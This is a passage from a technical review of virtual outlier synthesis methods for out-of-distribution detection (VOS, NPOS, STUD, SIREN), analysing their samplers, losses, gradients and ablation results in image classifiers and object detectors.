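| 128 | 3.6 | 74° | 1.1 | 49° |
| 512 | 7.2 | 82° | 2.3 | 66° |
| 2,048 | 14.3 | 86° | 4.5 | 78° |

For comparison, ten class directions spread as evenly as possible are 96° apart, so the halfway point between two of them is 48° from each. Every angle in the table is at least that large. At 86°, the candidate retains almost no information about its seed, so starting from an isolated feature rather than a typical one would make little difference.

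Choosing among candidates pushes the outliers still farther out. If the other features in a seed's class are close to it compared with the noise, the distance from a candidate to any of them is roughly the noise length, so the sampler keeps the candidate with the longest noise vector. In 128 dimensions with variance 0.1, the longest of 1,000 noise vectors has length about 4.3, compared with a typical length of 3.6. This assumes that the sampler compares raw candidates with the normalised queue. If it normalises the candidates first, it selects by direction, and the candidate it keeps is at almost 90° from its seed.

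The derivation also has a problem with the same numbers. For normalised features, D = 128 and σ² = 0.1, a kernel falls to e^−64 of its peak at the distance of a typical candidate. Any two real features are at most 2 apart, where the kernel is still at e^−20 of its peak. Even the most isolated real feature would therefore have a far higher estimated density than a typical candidate. If the threshold were set so that 5% of real features fell below it, the rejection step would accept practically every draw. At least 92% of the total variance of p̂ would come from the kernel rather than the data.

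In D dimensions, the noise is about as long as the gap between neighbouring features when σ is about that gap divided by √D. For a gap of 0.3 in 128 dimensions, σ² would be about 0.0007, less than a hundredth of the published value.

These results change if the seeds are not normalised, and the published formula centres the noise on h(x), not on the normalised z. If h(x) has length 10, for example, the gap of 0.3 between directions corresponds to 3 in the original space, and the matching σ² in 128 dimensions is 0.07, close to the published 0.1. At the same length in 512 dimensions, the typical candidate is 36° from its seed if 0.1 is the variance, and 13° if it is the standard deviation. The outliers could then lie near the edge of a class, as the method intends.

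The location of the outliers depends on the length of the features, which the classification loss does not control because it uses the cosine between a feature and its class prototype. Doubling the length of every feature leaves that cosine unchanged, so two networks with identical feature directions and identical accuracy could need noise variances that differ by a factor of four. VOS avoids this problem because its covariance estimate grows with the features. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) avoids it with a sampler that stays on the unit sphere.

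Adding noise of equal size in every direction assumes that the features vary about equally in every direction. If the features of ten classes vary mainly in ten of 512 directions, only about 2% of the squared noise length lies in those ten, and the other 98% moves the candidate in directions in which real features hardly vary. The Gaussian in VOS, by contrast, spreads its samples most along the directions in which the stored features vary most.

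### What the ablations tell

Tao and colleagues varied the settings on ImageNet-100, using a pretrained CLIP model, which matches images with captions. They trained its last two blocks for 20 epochs and averaged the results over four OOD datasets of plants, scenes and textures. The main run had an FPR95 of 5.76%, but five repeated runs averaged 7.43%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The main run's 5.76% is also the best value in the tables for p, the queue length and the starting epoch, so the chosen settings are the ones that did best on the test data. A difference of two points from 5.76% is therefore weak evidence.

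The starting epoch had the largest effect:

| First epoch with outliers | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 (%) | 9.36 | 5.79 | 5.76 | 16.21 | 32.68 |
| AUROC (%) | 98.03 | 98.61 | 98.74 | 97.34 | 94.62 |

Training ends after 20 epochs, so the last column is in effect a run without outliers. The 27-point gap between it and the main run is far larger than the variation between runs, so training against these outliers helps. This doesn't show that the outliers have to lie near isolated features. Using outliers from the first epoch is only a few points worse, perhaps because the pretrained features already separate the classes. Tao and colleagues suggest that features are not yet well formed early in training, the same reason Du and colleagues gave for starting VOS late.

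Tao and colleagues tried noise variances σ² of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10, so the noise is about 32 times longer at the largest setting than at the smallest. They describe NPOS as insensitive to moderate values and worse when the variance is too large. Between 0.01 and 1 alone, the noise becomes ten times longer, so if the outliers had to lie close to the boundary of the data, one would expect the result to depend strongly on σ² within this range.

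The NPOS paper attributes the decline at large variances to overlap between the outliers and ID data. This is plausible in two dimensions, where a long step from one cluster can easily end in another. In 512 dimensions, noise with variance 10 has a length of about 72, and the chance of it landing on another class is negligible. A more likely explanation is that the outliers become too easy to distinguish from real features, so the network learns nothing about the region in between.

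The number of candidates per boundary sample produced the strangest results:

| p | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 (%) | 19.26 | 10.75 | 5.76 | 8.72 | 10.59 |
| AUROC (%) | 96.25 | 97.96 | 98.74 | 98.28 | 98.12 |

The choice of p should barely change which outliers the sampler selects, although Tao and colleagues say a reasonably large p gives it a meaningful set of candidates. In 512 dimensions, the longest of 1,400 noise vectors is less than 1% longer than the longest of 600. If the choice depended on a single direction instead of length, the selected candidate would move only from about 2.9 to 3.2 standard deviations. Neither change can explain a drop of 13.5 points followed by a rise of almost five. The swing is also too large for run-to-run variation, unless some settings are much less stable than the main one. An effect of p on the number of outliers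 or their weight in the loss would be a better explanation, but the printed algorithm contains no such link.

More boundary samples helped up to a point:

| m | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 (%) | 10.63 | 9.94 | 8.52 | 7.41 | 6.12 | 8.77 | 7.43 |
| AUROC (%) | 98.14 | 98.21 | 98.34 | 98.49 | 98.70 | 98.15 | 98.51 |

FPR95 falls steadily as m rises from 100 to 300, although AUROC changes little and Tao and colleagues call NPOS insensitive to m. A small m restricts the seeds to the most isolated features, so if isolation were what made a seed useful, a small m should do at least as well. However, the printed algorithm also produces more outliers as m grows, which may hide a benefit of isolation. The ablations do not include an experiment with the same number of randomly chosen seeds, which would separate the two effects. In the nearest comparison,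 Du and colleagues found that adding noise to ordinary ID features produced poor outliers for an object detector. They used a different network and dataset, and their noise scale may not be comparable.

Tao and colleagues report that results barely changed for a neighbourhood size k between 100 and 500. Queues of 1,000 to 3,000 features per class gave an FPR95 between 5.76% and 8.75%, with no clear trend. They argue that a long queue makes the density estimate more accurate. However, ImageNet has at most about 1,300 training images per class, so a queue longer than that only adds older copies of images it already contains. A queue of 1,500 stores some images twice, and one of 3,000 stores most of them at least twice.

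When k-NN distance is measured within one class, a candidate can count as isolated even though it lies in another class. Measuring the distance across all classes removes this risk, which should improve detection if such cases are common. However, FPR95 rose from 5.76% to 7.99%, and AUROC fell from 98.74% to 98.38%. The two versions probably perform equally well, because 7.99% is within one standard deviation of the class-by-class version's average over repeated runs. This fits the geometry of a high-dimensional space, where adding a long noise vector to a feature rarely moves it into another class.

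*OVOR* (Huang, Chen and Hsu, 2024) uses NPOS for continual learning, in which a model learns groups of classes one after another without access to earlier images. The part of the classifier trained on one group tends to give high scores to images from other groups. *OVOR* reduces this confusion between groups by training each part to give low scores to virtual outliers. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, this raised final accuracy from 73.34% to 75.61% when the classes were split into ten groups.

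Huang and colleagues' version of the sampler differs from the original. It uses on average ten seeds per class, adds the same 600 noise vectors to each seed, and keeps the 160 most distant candidates per class across all seeds, so a single seed can supply many outliers. The listing has no step that normalises features. The number 600 comes from Tao and colleagues, but it was the worst value of p in their own ablation. Huang and colleagues also note that the sampler can return points that lie among the training features.

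Despite these differences, the noise scale again had almost no effect on accuracy, which was 75.57%, 75.61% and 75.59% for σ = 0.5, 1 and 2. The pseudocode treats σ as a variance and the main text treats it as a standard deviation, so the noise vectors became either two or four times longer over this range. Changing k from 100 to 50 or 150 lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.45 over five runs. Raising the number of seeds per class from 10 to 15 lowered it by about 1.2 points, so the more isolated seeds did better here, the opposite of the trend in m that Tao and colleagues found.

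## How virtual outliers change the network

A virtual outlier affects the network only through an extra term in the training loss. In both VOS and NPOS, this term trains a small classifier to tell outliers from real features. The classifier takes a single number, the energy, as input in VOS and the whole feature vector in NPOS. This difference determines which weights the outliers can change and whether the test score depends on those weights.

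### The uncertainty loss in VOS

Du and colleagues call the extra term the uncertainty loss. For one real input x and one outlier v, it is

L = −log p(x) − log(1 − p(v)), with p = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E))).

Here E is the energy computed from the logits, p is the estimated probability of being ID, and φ is a small network that maps one number to another. The full loss averages the two terms over real features and outliers. Du and colleagues give φ one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, while the example in pytorch-ood uses a linear layer.

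Take two classes, A and B, and let φ(E) = E + 3. The real feature belongs to class A.

| | Real feature | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of A and B | 4 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Energy E | −4.05 | −2.31 |
| φ(E) | −1.05 | 0.69 |
| Probability of being ID | 74.1% | 33.5% |
| Loss | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Push on the logits of A and B | +0.247 and +0.012 | −0.245 and −0.090 |

The last row is the negative gradient, the direction in which training moves each logit. The uncertainty loss raises both logits of the real feature, which lowers its energy, and lowers both logits of the outlier. Cross-entropy on the real feature raises logit A by 0.047 and lowers logit B by the same amount, so unlike the uncertainty loss, it leaves their sum unchanged.

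These directions are right only if φ is increasing. With φ(E) = −E − 3, the same formula would raise the energy of real features and lower that of outliers. The loss does not force φ to be increasing, and a linear layer starts with a random slope.

The sampler also does not guarantee the right direction. If the features were exactly Gaussian, the outliers would start with slightly lower average energy than real features. The function log Σ exp is convex, so spreading the features further around the same mean raises its average and lowers the average energy. In practice φ must have ended up increasing, because the published detectors rank most OOD objects correctly.

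The total loss combines the ordinary classification loss, the uncertainty loss with a weight of 0.1 and, for detectors, the loss for placing the boxes. The uncertainty loss starts two-thirds of the way through training for both detectors, and at epoch 40 in Du and colleagues' training instructions for CIFAR-10. The pytorch-ood version has no setting for when the uncertainty loss starts and applies it as soon as the queues are full. With CIFAR-10's 5,000 images per class and queues of 1,000, that happens during the first epoch, so a user who wants the published schedule has to switch losses by hand.

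Results depend heavily on the weight given to the uncertainty loss, although Du and colleagues describe the loss itself as free of hyperparameters. In their tests on PASCAL VOC with speckle noise as OOD data, AUROC was 82.64% at a weight of 0.01 and 83.41% at 0.1. It fell to 77.47% at 0.15 and to 57.46% at 0.5, where FPR95 was 99.33%. Mean average precision on the known classes also fell from 48.7% to 36.4% at a weight of 0.5, so too much weight on the outliers harms the detector itself.

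### A weight for each class

For object detectors, VOS gives each class a learnable weight wₖ in the energy:

E(x) = −log Σₖ wₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

Because wₖ exp(fₖ) equals exp(fₖ + log wₖ), the weight adds a constant to the logit of class k. This constant changes the energy but not the predicted class. Doubling every weight lowers every energy by 0.69, so only the ratios between weights affect how the energy ranks inputs. pytorch-ood replaces negative weights with zero, which removes their classes from the energy. Those weights then get no gradient from the loss, so the classes will probably stay excluded.

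Du and colleagues introduced the weights because the detection datasets are imbalanced. On BDD-100k, with a RegNet backbone, the learned weights followed the number of training objects per class.

The sampler could produce this pattern because it draws one outlier per class in each iteration, however rare the class is. With ten classes, a class with 0.1% of the boxes supplies 0.1% of the real features but 10% of the outliers. Around that class, outliers outweigh real features by a hundred to one, so high energy there reduces the loss, and a small wₖ produces high energy. As a result, the detector probably flags rare known objects as unfamiliar more often than common ones.

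### Comparing the alternatives

Du and colleagues compared their loss with three variants, keeping the sampler the same and using COCO images as OOD data. The last column gives mean average precision (mAP) on the known classes.

| Training data | Loss | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | VOS | 47.53 | 88.70 | 48.9 |
| PASCAL VOC | Constant class weights | 51.59 | 88.64 | 48.9 |
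| PASCAL VOC | Squared hinge | 49.75 | 87.90 | 46.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | Extra "unknown" class | 65.25 | 85.26 | 47.0 |
| BDD-100k | VOS | 44.27 | 86.87 | 31.3 |
| BDD-100k | Constant class weights | 49.25 | 85.35 | 30.9 |
| BDD-100k | Squared hinge | 54.29 | 83.47 | 29.5 |
| BDD-100k | Extra "unknown" class | 52.98 | 85.91 | 30.1 |

The squared hinge loss, from Liu and colleagues, penalises real inputs with energy above one fixed margin and outliers with energy below another, so it requires choosing two absolute energy levels. The logistic loss needs only a difference in energy between the two groups, because φ learns where to put the threshold. The logistic loss's advantage in FPR95 is 2.2 points on PASCAL VOC, which is small enough to be chance, and 10 points on BDD-100k. The hinge loss also lowers mAP on both datasets.

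The extra class does worst on PASCAL VOC, where its FPR95 is almost 18 points higher than that of VOS. Du and colleagues' explanation is that an additional class makes object classification harder. But the two losses are almost the same. If u is the logit of the extra class, the softmax probability of "unknown" is

exp(u) / (exp(u) + Σₖ exp(fₖ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E + u))).

This is the outlier probability in VOS, 1 − p, with φ(E) = E + u. In the example above, an extra class with a constant logit of 3 gives the outlier the same 66.5% probability of being unknown. The loss on real features also matches, at 0.349, which is the ordinary cross-entropy of 0.049 plus the uncertainty loss of 0.300.

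The gap must therefore come from the remaining differences. The extra class has a logit that varies with the feature, no class weights in the energy, and a fixed slope instead of a learned φ. If the outliers entered the classification loss at full weight, they also had ten times the weight that VOS gives them. The tests with different weights make this a plausible cause, although a weight of 0.5 lowered mAP far more than the extra class did.

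### The two losses in NPOS

NPOS also uses a logistic loss for outliers, with weight 0.1, but its φ takes the whole feature vector. The sign convention is reversed, so a high φ means ID:

R_open = −log [1 / (1 + exp(φ(v)))] − log [exp(φ(h)) / (1 + exp(φ(h)))],

where v is an outlier and h a real feature. In principle, φ can use differences that never reach the logits, such as distance from the data in directions that the classifier ignores. In their main experiments, Tao and colleagues gave φ a single hidden layer of 16 units, so it depends on at most 16 directions of the feature vector. That may be enough, because the noise that creates the outliers is equally large in every direction.

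For classification, NPOS replaces the usual linear layer with one prototype vector μⱼ per class. The logit of class j is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the prototype,

fⱼ = h·μⱼ / (‖h‖ ‖μⱼ‖),

and the compact embedding loss is the cross-entropy

R_closed = −log [exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ / (τ‖f‖))],

where y is the correct class, f is the vector of all cosines, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax separates the classes. The loss pulls a feature's direction towards its own prototype and away from the others. Tao and colleagues wanted tight classes because the sampler depends on the quality of the features, and replacing this loss with ordinary cross-entropy made detection worse.

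With the pretrained CLIP model, the prototypes are fixed embeddings of the class names. In networks trained from scratch, each prototype is a moving average of the normalised features of its class. Each update weights the old prototype by 0.95 and the new feature by 0.05, then rescales the result to length one.

At test time, NPOS discards φ and scores an input by its largest softmax probability,

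S(x) = maxⱼ [exp(fⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(fₖ/τ)].

A low S means OOD. Unlike the training loss, this formula does not divide by ‖f‖. Suppose one feature has cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 with two prototypes, and another has 0.45 and 0.05. With τ = 0.1, the training softmax gives both features a probability of 99.99% for the first class, because dividing by ‖f‖ removes the factor of two. The test score separates them, at 99.97% and 98.2%.

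Cosines shrink together like this when a feature has a large component perpendicular to all the prototypes. As printed, the compact embedding loss does not penalise that component, so it makes features compact only in the directions that the prototypes span.

The temperature τ is also hard to reconcile with the formula. It is 0.1 for training from scratch. For CLIP on ImageNet-100, Tao and colleagues tried values from 5 to 10 and found the lowest FPR95, 5.76%, at 8, compared with 13.83% at 5 and 8.92% at 10. Dividing by 8 would make the softmax almost flat, and with 100 classes, the correct one could never get a probability above about 1.1%. The experiments may have multiplied by τ instead.

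### Where the gradients go

The adapted VOS script in pytorch-ood detaches each feature when it enters a queue, so gradients cannot flow back from the stored copy into the network that computed it. The script computes the class means and covariance matrix only from these copies. The sampling function could pass gradients back to the mean and covariance, but those gradients could not reach the encoder, the part of the network below the penultimate features.

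The code then sends the outliers through the last linear layer, the energy and φ. Real features follow the same path but keep their connection to the encoder. The direct effects are therefore:

| Weights | Outlier term | ID term |
|---|---|---|
| φ and class weights | Yes | Yes |
| Last linear layer | Yes | Yes |
| Encoder | No | Yes |

In the worked example, the uncertainty loss moves class A's weight vector in the last layer in proportion to 0.247h − 0.245v, which is nearly proportional to the difference between the real feature h and the outlier v. But VOS centres its outliers on the class mean, so h and v have the same average over many pairs, and most of this update cancels. The last layer can use only the remaining differences between the two groups, such as their shape or spread.

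The encoder has more freedom. The ID term moves each real feature in the direction that lowers its energy, mainly along the weight vector of its class. But if the whole class moves together, the gain is temporary, because the new features enter the queue and later outliers are sampled around the new mean. The queue can lag behind the encoder by about a hundred batches, but a lasting advantage requires real features whose energies differ from those of Gaussian draws with the same mean and the shared covariance.

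VOS assumes that the features of each class are Gaussian with the same spread, but its uncertainty loss rewards the encoder for making the features less Gaussian or giving the classes different spreads.

In NPOS, the outlier term can directly change even less of the network. The prototypes are either fixed or moving averages, so φ is the only part above the features that learns by gradient descent. If the outliers are detached, they directly update only φ, which NPOS discards after training.

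In their algorithm, Tao and colleagues update the encoder and φ from the combined loss but do not specify whether gradients pass through the outliers. For most outliers they probably can't, because the seeds come from a queue that mainly holds features from earlier batches, and training software normally discards the information needed for gradients once a batch is finished. A seed from the current batch could still carry a gradient. The outlier term would then push this real feature towards the region that φ labels as OOD, while the ID term pushed it the other way.

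Detached outliers affect the encoder in two steps. They train φ to recognise a region as OOD, and the ID term then moves real features towards higher φ. The gradient on a real feature is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its estimated probability of being ID. At p = 60% this factor is 0.4, and at 99.9% it is 0.001. Outliers that φ easily distinguishes from real features therefore soon have almost no effect on the encoder. This fits the decline that Tao and colleagues found at very large noise variances.

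### What this means for the test scores

The published VOS test score is p, the probability from the logistic loss. If φ is increasing, p ranks inputs as the energy does, so FPR95 and AUROC are the same for both. A φ with 512 hidden units could instead increase over some energies and decrease over others, and the rankings would then differ. The evaluation commands from Du, Wang and colleagues select the energy for both classifiers and detectors, and pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.webo* uses the class-weighted energy without φ. Dropping φ does VOS little harm, because the energy still depends on the last layer, which was trained directly on the outliers.

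The energy also keeps two weaknesses that no choice of outliers can remove. The first, as in the one-feature example, is that the energy falls without limit as a feature moves away from the data in a direction in which at least one logit grows. Training can change the slope, but because the last layer is linear, the logits cannot turn back down. A φ that rises again at very low energies could correct this, but VOS places no outliers there to train φ to do this.

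The other weakness is that the energy depends only on the few directions the last layer measures, so an unfamiliar object that differs from a known one only in other directions gets the same score. *FEVER-OOD* (Medina, 2025) proposes changing energy-based training to address vulnerabilities of the score, and reports an FPR95 of 28.22% on CIFAR-10, against 33.66% for the baseline.

The cosine score in NPOS behaves differently in both cases. It ignores the length of a feature, so a distant point gets the same score as a nearby one in the same direction. Extra distance in that direction therefore doesn't make a point score as more ID, but it doesn't help reject the point either. A component perpendicular to all the prototypes does affect the score, because it lengthens the feature without changing any dot product, which shrinks all the cosines.

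This suggests how NPOS can benefit from outliers even though it discards φ. The noise that creates the outliers lies mostly outside the few directions that the prototypes span, so φ can learn to treat large components there as a sign of OOD data. The ID term then trains the encoder to shrink those components in real features. The cosines of those features rise, and the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs becomes stricter. The compact embedding loss, which divides by ‖f‖, would not do this by itself.

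The benefit may not carry over to real OOD images, whose features pass through the same changed encoder. If these features also move towards the prototypes, the gap may not widen. The encoder could also satisfy φ by changing only the length of the features, which the cosine score ignores. But the large gain that Tao and colleagues measured on ImageNet-100 when they added the outliers must have come from changes in the encoder, since φ plays no part in the test score.

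## Object detection and video

An image classifier gives one score to a whole picture. If a street photograph contains cars, a pedestrian and a moose, that score cannot show which of them is unfamiliar. Du and colleagues therefore developed VOS mainly for object detectors, which can score each box separately. But an object gets a score only if the detector has drawn a box around it.

### From images to scored boxes

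The main experiments use Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object. The second computes a feature for each region, classifies the region and adjusts its box. The detector then drops boxes with low confidence and removes duplicates. Only the remaining boxes receive an OOD score.

A detector can therefore treat an unknown object in one of three ways. It can draw a box and accept the object as a known class, draw a box and flag the object as OOD, or draw no box at all. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindMeIfYouCan* that training encourages the last outcome, because a detector learns to find the known classes and ignore everything else. Du and colleagues aim VOS only at unknown objects that the detector accepts as known, not at those it ignores.

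### The benchmark and the main results

Du and colleagues built a benchmark from two ID datasets and two sources of OOD images, COCO and OpenImages, another large collection of labelled photographs:

| ID data | Classes | Training images | ID test images | COCO images | OpenImages images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 20 | 16,551 | 4,952 | 930 | 1,761 |
| BDD-100k | 10 | 69,853 | 10,000 | 1,880 | 1,761 |

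The evaluation treats every box on an ID test image as ID and every box on an OOD image as OOD, so it doesn't need to match boxes with labelled objects. This is correct only if the OOD images contain no known classes, so Du and colleagues inspected them by hand.

The table compares VOS with the energy score on an ordinary detector and with CSI, a self-supervised method that trains on rotated images. All three use a ResNet-50 backbone. In each pair of numbers, the first is for COCO and the second is for OpenImages.

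| ID data | Method | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Energy | 56.89 / 58.69 | 83.69 / 82.98 | 48.7 |
| PASCAL VOC | CSI | 59.91 / 57.41 | 81.83 / 82.95 | 48.1 |
| PASCAL VOC | VOS | 47.53 / 51.33 | 88.70 / 85.23 | 48.9 |
| BDD-100k | Energy | 60.06 / 54.97 | 77.48 / 79.60 | 31.2 |
| BDD-100k | CSI | 47.10 / 37.06 | 84.09 / 87.99 | 30.6 |
| BDD-100k | VOS | 44.27 / 35.54 | 86.87 / 88.52 | 31.3 |

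VOS keeps the detector's accuracy on known classes. With PASCAL VOC as the known data and COCO as the outliers, it lowers FPR95 by 9.4 points relative to the energy score, about three times VOS's standard deviation of 2.9. On BDD-100k it beats the energy score by more, but CSI comes within 2.8 and 1.5 points of VOS on the two outlier test sets, which is about the variation between runs. A Mahalanobis-distance baseline that fails on PASCAL VOC comes within two points of VOS's AUROC on BDD-100k. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with a RegNet lowered VOS's FPR95 on BDD-100k to 36.61% and 27.24%, a larger change than the gap between VOS and CSI.

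FPR95 is a share of the boxes drawn, so it can fall even if the number of mistakes hardly changes. With BDD-100k as ID data, the VOS detector drew 25% more boxes on OOD objects than the ordinary one. Du and colleagues do not specify the OOD dataset for this figure. If it holds for COCO, the VOS detector would draw 125 boxes for every 100 from the ordinary detector, and the energy score would accept 55 of them as known, compared with 60 of the ordinary detector's 100. The rate would fall by about a quarter, but the number of boxes wrongly accepted would fall by only 8%. Most of the improvement in the rate would come from extra boxes that the detector flags as unknown. These are still useful if they cover real objects that the ordinary detector would have missed.

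### How much the choice of outliers matters

The comparison of outlier sources on PASCAL VOC looks different once it includes a detector trained without outliers. COCO is the OOD dataset.

| Outliers used in training | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Real images from OpenImages | 90.18 |
| VOS | 88.70 |
| Plain Gaussian noise | 85.98 |
| None (energy score) | 83.69 |
| Proposals with high background probability | 77.26 |
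| Trainable noise added to ID features | 66.67 |
| Random negative proposals | 66.03 |
| All negative proposals | 63.45 |

VOS improves on the energy score by 5.0 points, and plain noise alone improves on it by 2.3, nearly half as much. Fitting the Gaussians and sampling their tails adds the other 2.7 points, which is not far above the variation between runs.

The gain from noise may be unrelated to where the noise vectors lie, because adding any outliers also turns on the uncertainty loss, whose ID term changes the encoder.

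Training on real outlier images did only 1.5 points better than VOS, but Du and colleagues used the Outlier Exposure loss for it instead of the VOS loss. Better outliers might therefore improve VOS by more than 1.5 points.

Most of the alternatives did worse than using no outliers. Training on all negative proposals, the first-stage regions that match no labelled object, lowered AUROC by 20 points, even though these regions are real and need no extra collection. Du and colleagues attribute the drop to the proposals being too close to the ID data. For example, a region covering half a car may count as negative while a slightly larger one counts as a car, and the loss then pushes two similar features towards opposite energies. Choosing regions with a high background probability reduces the drop, but AUROC is still six points below that of the detector without outliers.

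### Unknown objects from video

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, take outliers from the unlabelled content of videos. A driving video with labels for cars and pedestrians also shows trees, billboards and street lights. Their method, STUD (Spatial-Temporal Unknown Distillation), combines the features of such objects into virtual outliers. For each labelled object i in a frame, it does the following:

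1. It picks three reference frames at random from within nine frames before or after.
2. In each reference frame, it ranks the proposals by energy and keeps those between the 40th and 60th percentiles.
3. It measures how much each remaining proposal j differs from object i, using the squared distance sᵢⱼ between their encodings from a small convolutional network.
4. It averages the proposals' features hⱼ, giving more weight to dissimilar ones: oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

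The result oᵢ is the outlier for object i. If three proposals have dissimilarities of 1, 2 and 4, their weights are 4%, 11% and 84%. The weights grow exponentially with squared distance, so one very dissimilar proposal can dominate the average. Training then uses the logistic loss from VOS, with a single learned slope in place of the network φ.

STUD doesn't fit a density or need a noise scale, so the shape of the feature distribution matters less than in VOS or NPOS. It assumes that unlabelled objects in the training videos resemble the unknown objects the detector will encounter later, and it relies on the energy filter to find them. Because the filter uses ranks, it selects proposals from every frame, whether or not they show unknown objects. In a frame with 50 proposals ranked from lowest energy to highest, it keeps ranks 20 to 30. If the first 35 all show cars, the "unknown" object is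 a mixture of cars.

Averaging also moves the outliers inwards, because the equally weighted average of n independent features is closer to their common mean than a typical feature is, by a factor of √n. STUD's outliers therefore tend to lie between real features, while VOS's lie just outside them. In high dimensions both regions can be sparse, because most features lie far from the mean.

The next table lists FPR95 and then AUROC for models with a ResNet-50 backbone. nuImages contains driving scenes, and YouTube-VIS contains video clips with 40 labelled classes.

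| ID data | OOD data | Energy | CSI | STUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | COCO | 78.36 / 73.75 | 69.38 / 80.85 | 52.18 / 85.67 |
| BDD100K | nuImages | 86.02 / 67.08 | 80.06 / 72.59 | 77.57 / 75.67 |
| YouTube-VIS | COCO | 91.77 / 70.58 | 80.21 / 73.89 | 79.82 / 75.55 |
| YouTube-VIS | nuImages | 91.78 / 59.05 | 84.85 / 68.84 | 76.93 / 71.48 |

Mean average precision fell slightly, from 31.0% to 30.5% on BDD100K and from 24.8% to 24.5% on YouTube-VIS. STUD has the highest AUROC in each row, and again when Du and colleagues repeated the tests with a RegNet backbone. On BDD100K with COCO, its FPR95 is 10.9 points below that of the best baseline, Mahalanobis distance, but with RegNet its lead over the best baseline, CSI, shrinks to half a point.

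The results are much worse when the OOD images also show streets. For the BDD100K detector, AUROC is ten points lower on nuImages than on COCO. COCO consists mostly of everyday photographs, so the detector may score higher there partly because it recognises a different kind of picture rather than an unfamiliar object.

STUD's results are not directly comparable with those of VOS. STUD uses the video version of BDD100K, which has eight classes instead of ten and 273,406 training frames. With COCO as the out-of-distribution data, the same energy score has an FPR95 of 78.36% in the STUD experiments and 60.06% in the VOS experiments. STUD also does not include VOS among its baselines.

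### Which parts of STUD help

Du and colleagues replaced STUD's outliers with simpler ones on BDD100K:

| Outliers used in training | AUROC on COCO (%) | AUROC on nuImages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 73.75 | 67.08 |
| GAN images | 78.33 | 66.50 |
| Random object | 79.61 | 70.42 |
| Negative proposal | 80.94 | 72.92 |
| Blended images | 81.76 | 70.17 |
| Most dissimilar object | 83.04 | 71.38 |
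| One object with medium energy | 83.60 | 71.24 |
| Gaussian noise added to ID features | 83.64 | 71.50 |
| STUD | 85.67 | 75.67 |

Noise again accounts for much of the gain, 83% on COCO and about half on nuImages, without any video. Here the noise is added to real features, a method that did far worse than using no outliers in the PASCAL VOC experiment. Blended images and negative proposals also change from harmful to helpful. The ID data differ between the experiments, and the noise scale may too. A ranking of outlier sources on one detector therefore does not reliably predict their ranking on another.

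Which objects are averaged matters less than whether the detector is trained with outliers. Using the 20% of proposals with the lowest energy, which are the most likely to show known objects, gave an AUROC of 83.66% on COCO, ten points above the detector trained without outliers. Using the 20% with the highest energy gave 82.46%, and using no filter gave 82.87%. Du and colleagues suggest that the network quickly memorises outliers that are too easy.

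The averaging helps only with several frames. Using one reference frame instead of three lowered AUROC by 5.24 points to 80.43%, which is below the 83.60% from a single medium-energy object without averaging. The frames also have to be close in time, since sampling them from the entire video lowered AUROC to 80.35%.

These tests use the same OOD images as the main results, and the published energy range and loss weight are the best in their tables. FPR95 on COCO was 52.18% with a loss weight of 0.05, but rose to 59.52% at 0.04 and 57.37% at 0.06. Those changes would reduce the 10.9-point lead over the best baseline to 3.5 and 5.7 points, respectively.

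STUD also tests the extra "unknown" class as an alternative to the logistic loss. With STUD's outliers, this alternative had an AUROC of only 59.40% on COCO. Du and colleagues again attribute the poor result to harder object classification, but mean average precision was 30.8%, higher than STUD's own 30.5%, so something else must have harmed OOD detection.

### Shaping features without outliers

Du, Gozum and colleagues, in *SIREN*, leave out the outliers and train the features to form tight clusters. A small network maps each object's feature to a vector r of length one, with 16 dimensions for PASCAL VOC and 64 for BDD-100k. SIREN models each class c with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the analogue of a round Gaussian on the unit sphere:

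p(r | c) = Z(κ_c) exp(κ_c μ_c·r),

where μ_c is the mean direction, κ_c controls how tightly the class clusters around it, and Z makes the density integrate to one. The loss is the cross-entropy of the class probabilities that this model implies. If every class had the same κ, the factors Z would cancel and leave a softmax over cosines with temperature 1/κ, much like the compact embedding loss in NPOS. SIREN learns κ separately for each class, so it does not force all classes to have the same spread. This freedom contributes little: AUROC was 78.23% with learned values and 77.67% with κ fixed at 10.

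At test time, the detector scores a box either by its highest density under the class distributions or by its k-NN distance to the training vectors. Du and colleagues tested both scores on Faster R-CNN and Deformable-DETR, a newer transformer-based detector. All AUROC values below use PASCAL VOC as ID data.

| Detector | Method | COCO (%) | OpenImages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | k-NN distance, ordinary training | 87.14 | 84.54 |
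| Faster R-CNN | VOS | 88.70 | 85.23 |
| Faster R-CNN | SIREN, density score | 85.36 | 82.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | SIREN, k-NN distance | 89.67 | 88.80 |
| Deformable-DETR | k-NN distance, ordinary training | 62.15 | 59.64 |
| Deformable-DETR | VOS | 54.40 | 52.77 |
| Deformable-DETR | SIREN, density score | 76.10 | 71.05 |
| Deformable-DETR | SIREN, k-NN distance | 78.23 | 74.93 |

On Faster R-CNN, replacing the energy score with k-NN distance gives about 70% of VOS's gain in AUROC on both OOD datasets, without changing the training. SIREN with k-NN distance does better than VOS and trains in 2.1 hours, compared with 4.3 for VOS. SIREN's density score does worse than k-NN distance on both detectors, even though its loss trains the features to fit that density.

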